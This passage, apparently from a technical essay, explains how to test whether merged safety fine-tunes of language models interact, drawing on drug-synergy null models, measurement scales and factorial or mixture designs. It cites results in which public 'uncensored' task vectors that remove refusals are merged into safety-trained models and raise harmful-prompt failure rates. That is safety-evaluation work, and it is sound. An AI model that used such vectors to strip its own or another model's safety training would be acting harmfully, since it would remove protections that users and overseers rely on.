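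*MuSyC is a consensus framework that unifies multi-drug synergy metrics* (Wooten, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) argues that passing the sham test makes a null model worse for real combinations. If a drug works only when it fills all three binding sites on a molecule, two portions of that drug can fill the sites in any mixture, but two different drugs may not be able to share them. A null model that assumes they can overestimates the combined effect of drugs with steep dose-response curves (Hill slopes above 1) and underestimates it for drugs with shallow ones (Hill slopes below 1). Loewe additivity therefore overstates antagonism for steep curves and synergy for shallow ones. Wooten and colleagues found this trend in a screen of more than 22,000 cancer drug combinations.

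How far the objection applies to merging depends on the directions of the vectors. If B's vector is a multiple of A's, adding B is the same as adding more of A, and Loewe additivity holds exactly. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, a dose of one may not be able to substitute for a dose of the other.

### Potency and maximum effect

A merge can do better than predicted because each fine-tune works at a lower coefficient, or because the merge reaches a score that neither fine-tune reaches alone at any coefficient. A single combination index doesn't distinguish these cases. Two newer models from drug research use the whole curve of score against coefficient, or a grid of merges at different coefficients.

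*Searching for Drug Synergy in Complex Dose–Response Landscapes* (Yadav, Wennerberg and colleagues, 2015) introduced zero interaction potency, or ZIP. It assumes that adding B improves the starting point of A's curve but leaves A's potency and slope unchanged. The expected result is the Bliss prediction calculated from fitted curves, and a score called delta measures how far the real combination departs from it. Fitting curves makes ZIP less sensitive to a single noisy measurement. Yadav and colleagues write that delta is zero for a sham combination, but Wooten and colleagues list ZIP among the models that fail the sham test. The calculation for the steep curve above supports Wooten and colleagues, since ZIP also predicts that 81% of failures will remain.

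MuSyC, Wooten and colleagues' framework, fits a surface to the whole grid and estimates each kind of interaction separately. Its potency parameters measure how much one drug changes the dose of the other required for a given effect. A value of 2 would mean that, with A present, half as much B has the same effect. There is one parameter for each direction because the two drugs can affect each other differently. In one strain of malaria, mefloquine made halofantrine more potent, while halofantrine made mefloquine less potent. A further parameter compares the maximum effect of the combination with that of the stronger drug. If a base model fails on 40% of prompts, and the failure rate levels off at 15% with A, 8% with B and 4% with the merge, the merge adds 4 points to B's maximum improvement of 32 points, or 12.5%.

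In a safety merge, synergy in potency would let a developer reach the same failure rate with smaller weight changes, which may do less harm to other abilities. Synergy in maximum effect would let the merge handle prompts that neither A nor B alone could fix at any strength. The two can also conflict. Wooten and colleagues describe a pair of cancer drugs that reached a greater maximum effect together but reduced each other's potency, and the highest-single-agent model missed the benefit. A merge with the same pattern could look antagonistic at coefficients of 0.4 and synergistic at 0.8.

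Interactions may also appear in only part of the grid. Anceschi and colleagues exposed worms to lead and benzo[a]pyrene, a pollutant from burning, and scored the damage to 7,558 neurons. The two chemicals were synergistic mainly at moderate levels of benzo[a]pyrene combined with high levels of lead. The evidence was strong against the Hand model and an extended form of Loewe additivity, and moderate against Bliss independence.

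MuSyC requires a larger experiment. For two drugs, it has twelve parameters, though the two that describe changes in slope did not improve the fit in the data Wooten and colleagues examined. Testing six coefficients, including zero, for each of two fine-tunes would mean scoring 36 models. *SynergyFinder 3.0*, an update to a web tool for analyzing drug combinations, offers MuSyC as a follow-up for interpreting combinations already identified with simpler models. It also warns that MuSyC generally assumes S-shaped curves that never reverse direction.

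### Where a coefficient stops behaving like a dose

Some coefficient curves reverse direction. Gemma-3-12B scored about 43.2% on MMLU-Pro near a coefficient of 0.1 and again at 0.7, so two coefficients give the same score and the combination index is ambiguous. A more flexible curve, which SynergyFinder's *User Documentation* recommends for U-shaped data, would fit better but would still cross the target score twice.

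Larger coefficients can also damage the model. When Hu and colleagues raised the instruction-tuning vector's coefficient past 1.0, the IFEval score fell from 75.4% at 1.1 to 58.8% at 1.5 and 10.3% at 2.0. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.1% at 1.1 to 0.6% at 2.0. Adding two equally long task vectors at full strength moves the weights about 1.4 times as far as adding one if the vectors are at right angles, and twice as far if they point the same way. Damage from moving the weights too far could then be mistaken for antagonism between two safety behaviors.

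Over-scaling is a particular problem for Loewe additivity, which may need scores at coefficients too large to give a usable model. In the constructed example with slopes of 1, A alone would need a coefficient of 4.7 to match the merge's 7% failure rate. Toxicologists face similar limits. For example, Anceschi and colleagues could not test higher doses of lead on worms because the lead stopped dissolving in the liquid the worms lived in.

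Loewe additivity also can't be applied if one fine-tune never reaches the target. If a debiasing fine-tune doesn't affect refusals, for example, no coefficient of it alone produces the desired refusal rate, so its fraction in the index is undefined. This is common in drug screens. In the ZIP paper by Yadav and colleagues, the combination index could not be calculated for 135 of the 466 drugs paired with the cancer drug ibrutinib. The other null models can still be used when one fine-tune is truly inactive, because response additivity, Bliss independence and highest single agent all predict that the merge will score the same as the active fine-tune alone. Any difference then means that the debiasing vector has changed how the refusal vector works.

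A coefficient has no fixed unit, so 0.5 on a vector of length 10 changes the weights as much as 1.0 on a vector of length 5. This doesn't affect the combination index, because each fraction compares a fine-tune with itself, but "equal parts of A and B" has little meaning when the vectors differ in length. Norm matching gives the vectors a common length, but it doesn't make them equally potent. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two public fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B that were meant to remove its refusals, and measured the length of each task vector against a reference vector. The model whose vector was 0.12 times as long as the reference failed on 63% of harmful prompts, while the model whose vector was 0.96 times as long failed on 21%, almost the same as the original model's 20%.

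### Coefficient curves on different base models

Ma and colleagues' benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, contains an unusually full set of coefficient curves for safety. They took three models that already had safety training and added one of two task vectors to each. One vector came from training on mathematics, and the other from a public "uncensored" version of the model that had lost most of its refusals. With four merging operators and five coefficients, this made 120 merged models, which they scored on 400 fixed harmful prompts. A response counted as a failure only if two automatic judges both marked it unsafe. The failure rates for plain addition were:

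| Base and vector | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 19.5% | 17.5% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Mistral-7B, math | 48.3% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncensored | 19.5% | 26.8% | 32.5% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uncensored | 17.0% | 18.2% | 24.7% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 53.0% |
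| Mistral-7B, uncensored | 48.3% | 50.7% | 57.8% | 59.0% | 62.7% | 65.2% |

The math vector reached nearly its full effect on Llama by a coefficient of 0.2, while the uncensored vector kept raising Llama's failure rate up to 1.0. Halving both coefficients would therefore remove little of the math vector's effect but more than half of the uncensored vector's. A developer who tested controls only at full strength would get a misleading prediction for an averaged merge.

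The four operators agreed to within 3.5 percentage points in every cell. But each model received only one vector, so TIES had no conflicting signs to resolve. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence about merges of two fine-tunes than it seems.

The effect of the math vector depended on the base model. It lowered the measured failure rate on Qwen and Llama but raised it by about 17 points on Mistral, where it did as much harm at full strength as the uncensored vector. Ma and colleagues suggest that Mistral's weaker safety training is easier for any merge to erode. That is plausible, but Mistral was the only one of the three models with weak safety training, and it differs from the other two in many other ways. Whatever the cause, a developer can't use a coefficient curve from one base model to predict a merge on another.

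The apparent safety benefit on Qwen and Llama was also largely an artifact of scoring. Much of it came from prompts that ask for copyrighted text. The two judges marked 21% of the answers to these prompts as failures, but the benchmark's official check, which looks for word-for-word copying, flagged none of the answers that Ma and colleagues rescored. The judges evidently made fewer mistakes as the math coefficient rose, so the error changed the shape of the curve as well as its height. A Loewe prediction based on that curve would treat the math vector as a dose of refusal training, although most of its measured effect on refusals came from scoring errors.

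## Can the choice of measurement scale create or remove an interaction?

Two fine-tunes can combine additively at one level of measurement and interact at the next. Merging adds weights, but a safety test measures a failure rate, and several calculations separate the two. The network uses its weights to turn the prompt into logits, which are raw scores for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, a decoding rule uses the probabilities to write an answer, and a judge marks the answer safe or unsafe.

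When safety behaviors are merged by plain addition, they combine additively in the weights by construction, but the merged model can still differ from one trained on both tasks together. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, proves that the two match exactly after one pass through the training data with the simplest form of gradient descent. From the second pass on, they differ by an amount that depends on the second derivatives of the training losses. The proof does not cover Adam and similar optimizers, which developers normally use.

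### The term that joins the two vectors

Let f be one output of the network on one prompt, such as the logit for a refusal minus the logit for compliance. Here A and B stand for the task vectors themselves, and a and b are the merge coefficients. Let g hold the slope of f with respect to each weight at the base model, and let H hold the second derivatives, which show how the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. The second-order Taylor expansion around the base is

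f(base + aA + bB) ≈ f(base) + a(g·A) + b(g·B) + ½a²(A′HA) + ½b²(B′HB) + ab(A′HB)

A′ is A written as a row, which makes A′HB a single number. The same expansion for the single-vector controls gives

f(base + aA) ≈ f(base) + a(g·A) + ½a²(A′HA)

f(base + bB) ≈ f(base) + b(g·B) + ½b²(B′HB)

Subtracting both controls from the merge and adding back the base leaves

interaction ≈ a·b·(A′HB)

Every term that depends on only one vector cancels, including the bend in that vector's coefficient curve. If B is a copy of A, however, the remaining term is ab(A′HA), which reflects that same bend and causes the false interaction in the sham test.

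Halving both coefficients halves the linear effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter, so small updates should be nearly additive in the logits. For example, a network whose output is the product of two weights in successive layers, both equal to 2, has a base output of 4. Task vector A adds 1 to the first weight and task vector B adds 1 to the second. Each alone gives 6, so the additive prediction for the merge is 8, but the merge gives 3 × 3 = 9. With both coefficients at 0.1 instead of 1, the merge gives 4.41 and the prediction is 4.40. A and B change different weights, so two task vectors can interact without overlapping.

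### Are real updates small enough?

If a network were exactly linear in its weights, H would be zero and no two vectors could interact in the logits. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites experimental support for the linear approximation in pretrained language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) proves a limit on the approximation's error when training penalizes distance from the base model, but notes that ordinary fine-tuning is not always close to linear.

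Image models depart from linearity much more clearly. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023), adding eight task vectors to a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave an average accuracy of 71.4%. Adding the same vectors to the model's linear approximation gave 57.1%. But additivity between vectors is a weaker requirement than linearity. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe weight disentanglement, in which each vector changes the output only on its own task's inputs, and the change doesn't have to be linear. Measured departures from this property were small near the base model and grew once the coefficients passed 1. Two refusal fine-tunes can't have this property, because both are meant to act on the same prompts.

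*Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) comes closer to measuring A′HB itself. It uses slopes to predict how adding 0.2 of one task's vector would change a CLIP model's logits on another task. Slopes taken at the model already fine-tuned on that other task gave a prediction whose cosine similarity to the real change was 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Slopes taken at the pretrained base gave 0.12. Without an interaction, the two predictions would have been the same. They were similar in size but differed in direction, so the interaction in the logits was at least as large as the added vector's own effect. That effect was small and changed only about 1% of the classifications.

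In pilot tests on language models fine-tuned with LoRA, the forecast from the base ranged from 0.11 to 0.68. For small language-model updates, it is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that logits are nearly additive, but a developer has to check this assumption. Small departures from additivity may also matter. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) traces functional interference to cross-terms that are small in each layer.

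### From logits to a failure rate

When a model chooses between two tokens, the difference between their logits is the log-odds of the choice, meaning the logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Suppose the first token settles whether the model refuses, and each fine-tune lowers the log-odds of failure by exactly 2 on every prompt, with no interaction. The failure rates on two prompts of different difficulty would be:

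| Prompt | Base | A or B alone | Response additivity predicts | Merge | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 95.3% | 73.1% | 51.0% | 26.9% | −24 points |
| Easier | 73.1% | 26.9% | −19.3% | 4.7% | +24 points |

The logits add exactly in both rows, but softmax alone produces 24 points of synergy on one prompt and 24 points of antagonism on the other.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, exaggerates the pattern. On the harder prompt, only the merged model refuses, so the two fine-tunes appear to work only together. On the easier prompt, either fine-tune alone is enough to produce a refusal, so adding the second appears to have no effect.

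A pass-or-fail threshold can also create an interaction when a judge rates whole answers. Suppose a judge rates harm from 0 to 10 and gives the base model 8, A 6, B 6 and the merge 4. These ratings are exactly additive. If a rating of 5 or more counts as a failure, only the merge passes, which is synergy under response additivity. If the cutoff is 7, only the base model fails, which is antagonism. Pass-or-fail scoring can also obscure an interaction that exists in the logits. Zhu and colleagues found a clear contrast between pairs of task vectors in next-token predictions, but coding tests did not reliably reproduce it.

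### The running example in log-odds

In the constructed example, the odds of failure are 40/60 = 0.667 for the base, 20/80 = 0.25 for A and 10/90 = 0.111 for B. Adding effects in log-odds means multiplying odds:

predicted odds = 0.25 × 0.111 / 0.667 = 0.0417

If the effects add on the log-odds scale, the predicted odds of failure are 0.0417, a failure rate of 4.0%. The merged model fails 7% of the time, 3 points more than predicted, so the combination is antagonistic on this scale. Its odds of failure are 1.8 times the predicted odds.

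Bliss independence is also additive, but on the logarithm of the failure rate, and it predicts 5%. The 1-point difference between the two predictions comes from softmax. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) splits the second derivative of a model's training loss, which is a negative log-probability, into one part from curvature in the logits and another from softmax. The softmax part remains even when the logits are linear. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, it creates an interaction between A and B equal to p(1 − p) times the product of their log-odds effects. Two fine-tunes that both reduce failures and add exactly in log-odds will therefore always look synergistic under Bliss independence.

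Another natural measure is the average number of harmful prompts per failure. The base model fails once in 2.5 prompts, A once in 5 and B once in 10. If the improvements were additive, the merge would fail once in 5 + 10 − 2.5 = 12.5 prompts, a failure rate of 8%. It fails once in 14.3 prompts, so the combination is synergistic on this scale.

| Scale on which the effects add | Predicted failure rate | Verdict on the 7% merge |
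|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (response additivity) | −10% | Antagonism, 17 points |
| Log-odds of failure | 4.0% | Antagonism, 3 points |
| Log of the failure rate (Bliss independence) | 5% | Antagonism, 2 points |
| Prompts per failure | 8% | Synergy, 1 point |

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example of the last reversal. On a 100-kilometer trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. Both changes are 10 km/h, but the first is larger when measured in hours per kilometer.

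On the log-odds scale, effects that add on every prompt may not add once failure rates are averaged across prompts. Suppose that on half of the prompts the base fails 90% of the time, each fine-tune 50% and the merge 10%, while on the other half the rates are 50%, 10% and 1.2%. The effects are exactly additive in log-odds within each half. Averaged over all prompts, the rates are 70%, 30% and 5.6%. Adding the effects in log-odds using these averages predicts a 7.3% failure rate for the merge, so the merge appears slightly synergistic.

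### Removable and direction-reversing interactions

Some interactions can be removed by an order-preserving change of scale, while others remain under every such change. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) made this distinction for memory experiments, in which psychologists measure the probability of recall but want to know how much information a person has retained. Usually they know only that more information means better recall, so they can't conclude anything definite about memory from an interaction that such a change could remove.

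For four models, some monotone (order-preserving) rescaling removes the interaction if each fine-tune moves the score in the same direction with and without the other. No such rescaling can remove it if either fine-tune's effect reverses direction.

Replacing the four scores with their ranks proves the first half of the rule. When both fine-tunes reduce failures, the base has the highest rate and the merge has the lowest. In the running example, the ranks are 3 for the base, 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for the merge. The additive prediction for the merge is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, which matches its rank, so there is no interaction on this scale. When one fine-tune raises failures and the other lowers them, the two parents have ranks 3 and 0, and the base and merge have ranks 1 and 2 in either order, so the additive prediction is again correct. Ranks are a poor way to report safety, but they show that an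 additive scale exists. The second half of the rule follows because rescaling can change the size of a drop or rise but not its direction.

| Case | Base | A alone | B alone | Merge | Effect of A without B, then with B | Removable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 40% | 20% | 10% | 7% | Lowers, lowers | Yes |
| Opposed fine-tunes | 40% | 20% | 60% | 30% | Lowers, lowers | Yes |
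| Reversing antagonism | 40% | 20% | 10% | 15% | Lowers, raises | No |
| Reversing synergy | 40% | 45% | 10% | 5% | Raises, lowers | No |
| Borderline | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% | Lowers, no change | Depends on an exact tie |

The highest-single-agent model is therefore useful for detecting antagonism, even though it is a weak test of synergy. If both fine-tunes help on their own and the merge is worse than the better one, the weaker fine-tune helps alone but hurts when added to the better one, and this antagonism holds on every scale. If the merge beats both parents, some scale always makes the effects additive, so four scores cannot establish synergy that holds on every scale between two fine-tunes that each help alone.

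Partial knowledge of the scale sometimes helps. Loftus shows that knowing the relationship between the hidden quantity and the score is S-shaped helps no more than knowing it is monotone, because an S bends both ways. But all four models in the running example pass more than half of the prompts, and in that range the log-odds curve bends only one way, so equal steps in log-odds give ever smaller gains in the pass rate. If A had raised the pass rate by more with B than without it, the synergy would also have held in log-odds. Instead, A raised the pass rate by 20 points alone and 3 points with B. A smaller gain in the pass rate is ambiguous because it can occur with or without antagonism in log-odds.

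A larger grid can also rule out every additive scale without any reversal. The pass rates below are an example from Loftus, relabeled as merges at three coefficients of each fine-tune:

| | B at 0 | B at 0.5 | B at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| A at 0.5 | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| A at 1 | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Every increase in either coefficient improves the score, but no additive scale fits these results. On an additive scale, each score would be the sum of a contribution from A and a contribution from B. A at 1 with B at 0.5 scores 70%, and A at 0.5 with B at 1 scores 65%, so the first pair of contributions must have the larger sum. Likewise, A at 0.5 with B at 0 must have a larger sum than A at 0 with B at 0.5, because they score 45% and 35%. Adding the two inequalities and canceling the shared terms implies that A at 1 with B at 0 must score higher than A at 0 with B at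 1, but the scores are 50% and 55%. A grid with six coefficients of each fine-tune has 400 three-by-three subgrids to check for such contradictions, though noise will produce some by chance.

Direction-reversing interactions seem to be uncommon, at least in psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from one year of a journal on aging. No rescaling could remove 4 of them, 20 were removable, and 42 were borderline. They also surveyed 100 students and staff, and 4 recognized a removable interaction.

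### Floors, ceilings and scores of exactly zero

Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list pass-or-fail outcomes and bounded scales among the situations in which interactions can appear or vanish depending on the scale. The problem is worst near 0% and 100%. For example, a base model might fail 99.8% of the time on a set of attacks. If fine-tunes A and B each lower the log-odds of failure by 3, the model still fails 95.3% of the time with either one alone, but only 50% of the time when they are merged. Response additivity predicts 91% for the merge, so two fine-tunes that look weak alone show 41 percentage points of synergy even though their effects on the log-odds are additive.

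With a small test set, both parents in that example might score exactly 100%. The result would then look like a borderline case, in which each fine-tune is useless alone and works only with the other. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against this reading because a condition that is too hard or too easy hides small differences, so finding no difference there is only weak evidence of no effect.

A floor effect can hide an interaction. If two fine-tunes each cut failures from 40% to 2%, Bliss independence predicts a 0.1% failure rate for the merge. On 200 prompts, a merge that matches this prediction and one that fails five times as often could both show no failures, though harder prompts would separate them.

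Scores of exactly 0% or 100% also have no finite log-odds. Statisticians often add half a failure and half a pass to the counts, which makes the calculation possible but makes the result depend on the size of the test. Zero failures in 200 prompts becomes log-odds of −6.0, and zero in 1,000 becomes −7.6. The estimated interaction would shift by 1.6 with no change in any model's score. A test of response additivity can use a zero directly, though a measured zero doesn't mean the true failure rate is zero.

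### Composite safety scores

Developers often average several tests into one safety score, and opposite interactions can cancel inside it. In this constructed case, the composite is the mean of the failure rate on harmful prompts and the over-refusal rate on harmless ones:

| Measure | Base | A alone | B alone | Predicted | Merge | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on harmful prompts | 40% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
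| Over-refusal | 5% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 25% | +10 points |
| Composite | 22.5% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0 |

The fine-tunes meet response additivity exactly on the composite score. On the separate tests, the merge refuses far more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. A measure from psychology called d′ ("d-prime") combines the two refusal rates into an estimate of how well a model tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is 1.9 for the base, 1.8 for each fine-tune and 2.0 for the merge, so the models barely differ in this ability, and most of the apparent safety gain comes from a greater readiness to refuse.

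Averaging scores across several attack types can hide interactions that offset each other, for example if a merge is synergistic on role-play prompts and antagonistic on prompts in other languages. Composites that take the worst score or multiply scores together can also create an interaction that none of the component tests has.

### Which scale should a tester choose?

Epidemiologists have argued over the same choice for decades. A well-known example is the 1979 study by Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman of American men who worked with asbestos insulation. Lung cancer killed about 11.3 per 100,000 a year among men with neither exposure, 58.4 among nonsmokers who worked with asbestos, 122.6 among smokers who did not, and 601.6 among men with both exposures. Adding the two effects predicts a rate of 169.7 for men with both exposures, far below the observed rate, while multiplying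 them predicts about 634, slightly above it.

Many epidemiologists prefer the additive scale for public health decisions because it shows how many people are affected. Removing asbestos would have prevented about 479 deaths per 100,000 smokers but only 47 per 100,000 nonsmokers. For a merge, the equivalent is the number of failures prevented. In the running example, A prevents 200 failures per 1,000 harmful prompts alone but only 30 once B is present, so 30 is the number to weigh against any over-refusal that A adds. Results on the additive scale depend on the mix of prompts, since each fine-tune has more failures to prevent on a set where the base model fails more often. Adding the two effects can also give an impossible prediction, such as a negative failure rate.

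The multiplicative scale suits independent safeguards, each of which stops a fixed fraction of whatever gets past the other. Geneticists often use it for pairs of mutations in yeast: if one mutation leaves 80% of normal growth and another leaves 50%, they expect 40% from both. A tester who uses this scale has to decide whether to apply it to failures or passes. Multiplying the fractions of failures that remain gives the Bliss prediction of a 5% failure rate, but applying the same rule to pass rates gives an impossible 80% × 90% / 60% = 120%.

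Log-odds avoid both problems because they keep predictions between 0% and 100% and give the same result whether we count passes or failures. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for pass-or-fail data, uses this scale by default. The scale also matches the logits when a single token decides the answer, but that justification is much weaker for a long answer marked by a judge. Geneticists sometimes estimate the scale itself by fitting a single curve between a hidden additive trait and the measured one across many combinations of mutations, but four models are too few to do this.

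When failure rates are low, log-odds additivity and Bliss independence predict nearly the same rate for the merge. With failure rates of 4% for the base, 2% for A and 1% for B, they predict 0.49% and 0.50%. The predictions can differ widely when the fine-tunes raise the rate. In the earlier over-refusal example, with rates of 2% for the base, 10% for A and 12% for B, Bliss independence predicted 19.2% for the merge. Log-odds additivity predicts 42.6%, because it treats each fine-tune as multiplying the odds of refusal by more than five. A merge that refuses 30% of harmless prompts would therefore be worse than expected under Bliss independence but better than expected under log-odds additivity.

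## Which models have to be built for a fair test?

A tester predicts the merged model's score from the scores of other models, whichever null model and scale they choose. If those other models differ from the merge in anything besides the missing task vector, that difference can look like an interaction.

### The factorial at the merge's own coefficients

The smallest fair test compares the base, the two single-vector controls and the merge. Statisticians call this a 2×2 factorial design because it covers every combination of A and B being present or absent. The controls must use the same coefficients as the merge, so if the merge averages two fine-tunes, the controls are base + 0.5A and base + 0.5B rather than the full fine-tunes.

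Comparing an averaged model with its full-strength parents can greatly overstate antagonism. Choudhary and colleagues averaged a refusal fine-tune with one that sorts medical prompts into four levels of harm. The sorting fine-tune was 77.0% accurate, the refusal fine-tune 0.8%, the base model 0.3% and the average 12.7%. Response additivity applied to the full-strength parents predicts 77.5%, so the average appears to show 65 points of antagonism. But the average contains only half of the sorting vector. If the base model plus half the sorting vector (base + 0.5A) also scored about 13%, halving the vector would explain the whole loss. If it scored 60%, adding the refusal vector would explain most of the loss. Choudhary and colleagues compared their merges only with full-strength parents, so their scores fit either explanation.

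The result at one pair of coefficients is also weak evidence of the result at another. In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (2026), a number-theory vector improved number-theory scores by 3.41 standard errors. Adding a counting-and-probability vector at a coefficient of 0.5 reduced the gain to 2.65, and a coefficient of 1.0 turned it into a loss of 0.74. Each of those merges needs its own control, a model with only the counting-and-probability vector at the same coefficient, because that vector might change number-theory scores by itself, and by different amounts at 0.5 and 1.0.

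A factorial design can also compare two nonzero strengths. *Optimization of YF17D-Vectored Zika Vaccine Production by Employing Small-Molecule Viral Sensitizers* did this with low and high concentrations of two compounds. For merges at 0.5 and 1.0, the interaction would show whether raising B from 0.5 to 1.0 changes the effect of raising A by the same amount. The interaction could be zero even if adding B at 0.5 had already removed most of A's benefit.

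### Grids and rays

A coefficient grid, which drug researchers call a checkerboard, extends the factorial to several strengths of each fine-tune. With n coefficients per fine-tune, including zero, the grid has n² models: the base, 2(n − 1) single-vector controls and (n − 1)² merges. *Optimized Rhombic Experimental Dynamic Checkerboard Designs to Elucidate Pharmacodynamic Drug Interactions* describes a 10×10 layout with one untreated condition, 18 with a single drug and 81 with both. Zhu and colleagues used a 7×7 grid of coefficients from 0 to 1.2, which gives 36 merges. Each merge has both of its controls in the grid, so the grid contains 36 factorials. These are not independent, because a bad measurement of one control distorts six of them and a bad measurement of the base distorts all 36.

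Makariadou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Synergy detection*, recommend measuring each drug alone before choosing the doses for a combination, ideally at seven doses, with two on each plateau and three on the slope. Evenly spaced coefficients can miss the slope. The math vector that Ma and colleagues added to Llama had nearly its full effect at a coefficient of 0.2, so a grid with steps of 0.2 would place almost every point on the plateau.

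A ray design fixes the ratio of the two coefficients and varies their size. With six nonzero coefficients for each behavior, one ray needs 19 models (the base, six of A alone, six of B alone and six merges), compared with 49 for the full grid. Foucquier and Guedj treat a fixed-ratio combination as a third agent with its own dose-response curve. That curve shows the coefficients at which the merge reaches a target score, and these are needed to calculate the combination index. Rays at unequal ratios often need extra controls. If A's coefficients run from 0.2 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2 and B's are always half as large, the tester must also score B alone at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

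Rays give no information about the ratios that fall between them. Makariadou and colleagues therefore recommend the checkerboard when researchers know little about how the drugs work, and rays when they have reason to focus on particular ratios. Foucquier and Guedj prefer several rays for finding the best ratio. A team that always merges at equal coefficients can use a single ray, but a checkerboard is more useful if the team is still choosing its coefficients.

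*Standardized assays to monitor drug sensitivity in hematologic cancers* describes two other partial grids. An anchored design fixes one drug's dose and varies the other's. This suits a developer who already ships a refusal fine-tune at full strength and wants to know how much honesty training to add. With six nonzero honesty coefficients, it takes 14 models, seven with the refusal vector and seven without. An x-shaped design tests both diagonals of the grid. One is the equal-coefficient ray, and along the other, A's coefficient rises as B's falls, so their total stays the same.

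### Averaging as a mixture experiment

A weighted average of two fine-tunes follows that second diagonal. If A has the proportion x, B has 1 − x, and neither can increase without reducing the other. Statisticians call this a mixture experiment. *What is a mixture design?*, from the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of steel, whose strength depends on its proportions of iron, nickel and other metals. The standard analysis uses a quadratic model named after the statistician Henry Scheffé:

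score = S_A·x + S_B·(1 − x) + K·x(1 − x)

S_A and S_B are the scores of the two full fine-tunes. Without the cross-term K, every blend's score would lie on a straight line between them. At x = 0.5, x(1 − x) is a quarter, so K is four times the gap between the half-and-half blend's score and the mean of S_A and S_B.

*Simplex-lattice designs*, also from NIST, applies the model to yarn. Average elongation was 11.7 for pure polyethylene yarn and 9.4 for pure polystyrene yarn, for a mean of 10.55. Their equal blend reached 15.3, which is 4.75 above that mean, so K = 4 × 4.75 = 19. NIST calls this synergistic blending. Polystyrene and polypropylene had a K of −9.6, which is antagonistic. Lower failure rates are better, so for them a negative K is synergistic and means that the averaged model is safer than the mean of its parents.

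The cross-term doesn't measure the same thing as the factorial interaction, because the base model plays no part in it. Suppose the two fine-tunes from the running example, which fail on 20% and 10% of prompts at full strength, give these results at half strength:

| Base | 0.5A | 0.5B | 0.5A + 0.5B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 20% | 8% | 20% | 10% |

Response additivity predicts 28 + 20 − 40 = 8% for the average, so the factorial interaction is zero. But the mean of the parents is 15%, so K = 4 × (8 − 15) = −28, which is strong synergistic blending.

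A little algebra shows where the −28 comes from. Suppose the failure rate is a quadratic function of the coefficients:

failure = base + pa + qb + ra² + sb² + tab

The terms r and s describe the bends in the two single-vector curves, and t describes the interaction. Setting a = x and b = 1 − x gives K = t − r − s. In the example, t is 0, r is 8 and s is 20, so the apparent synergy comes entirely from diminishing returns. Each fine-tune achieves more than half of its benefit at half strength, so combining both at half strength works better than using one at full strength.

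The mixture test passes the sham test, since K is zero for a fine-tune averaged with itself, whatever the shape of its curve. It also shows whether an averaged model improves on the mean of its parents, which is useful in practice. But it can't show whether B changes the effect of A.

A mixture model also assumes that only the proportions matter, not the total amount. Merges violate this assumption whenever the coefficients don't sum to one. A merge at a = b = 1 has the same proportions as an average but twice the total, so the cross-term can't predict its score.

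Treating the base as a third ingredient solves much of this problem. Any merge whose coefficients are nonnegative and total at most one is a weighted average of the base, A and B, with the base making up the remainder. NIST's smallest design for fitting a quadratic model to three ingredients has six blends, which are the six models in the table above. Scoring those six gives both the factorial interaction and the mixture cross-term.

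### Controls for length, damage and training

Choudhary and colleagues' refusal vector was four to five times as long as their sorting vector in every layer, and they suspected that this difference caused the sorting ability to disappear. They tried to test this by retraining the refusal model on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000. But the retrained model on its own refused 77.0% of attacks, down from 88.0%, so retraining had changed both the vector's length and the strength of the behavior.

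Norm matching changes a vector's length without retraining. Zhu and colleagues rescaled every vector to the median length in each experiment. This keeps one pair from looking more additive than another merely because it stays closer to the base. Rescaling a whole vector is the same as changing its coefficient. If the refusal vector is four times as long as the sorting vector, coefficients of 0.25 and 1.0 give them equal lengths, and that merge is already on the coefficient grid. Matching lengths layer by layer, however, produces new models, which need their own single-vector controls.

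The tester can replace B with a random vector of the same length to check whether any change of that size would weaken A. The tester scores the base plus the random vector, with and without A, and calculates the interaction as usual. Random changes can affect safety scores. *Panacea* (2025) added random noise to a model that fine-tuning had made harmful and found that the noise restored some safety but damaged the model's performance. The random vector should match B's length in each layer, since the same amount of noise may do more harm in some layers than in others.

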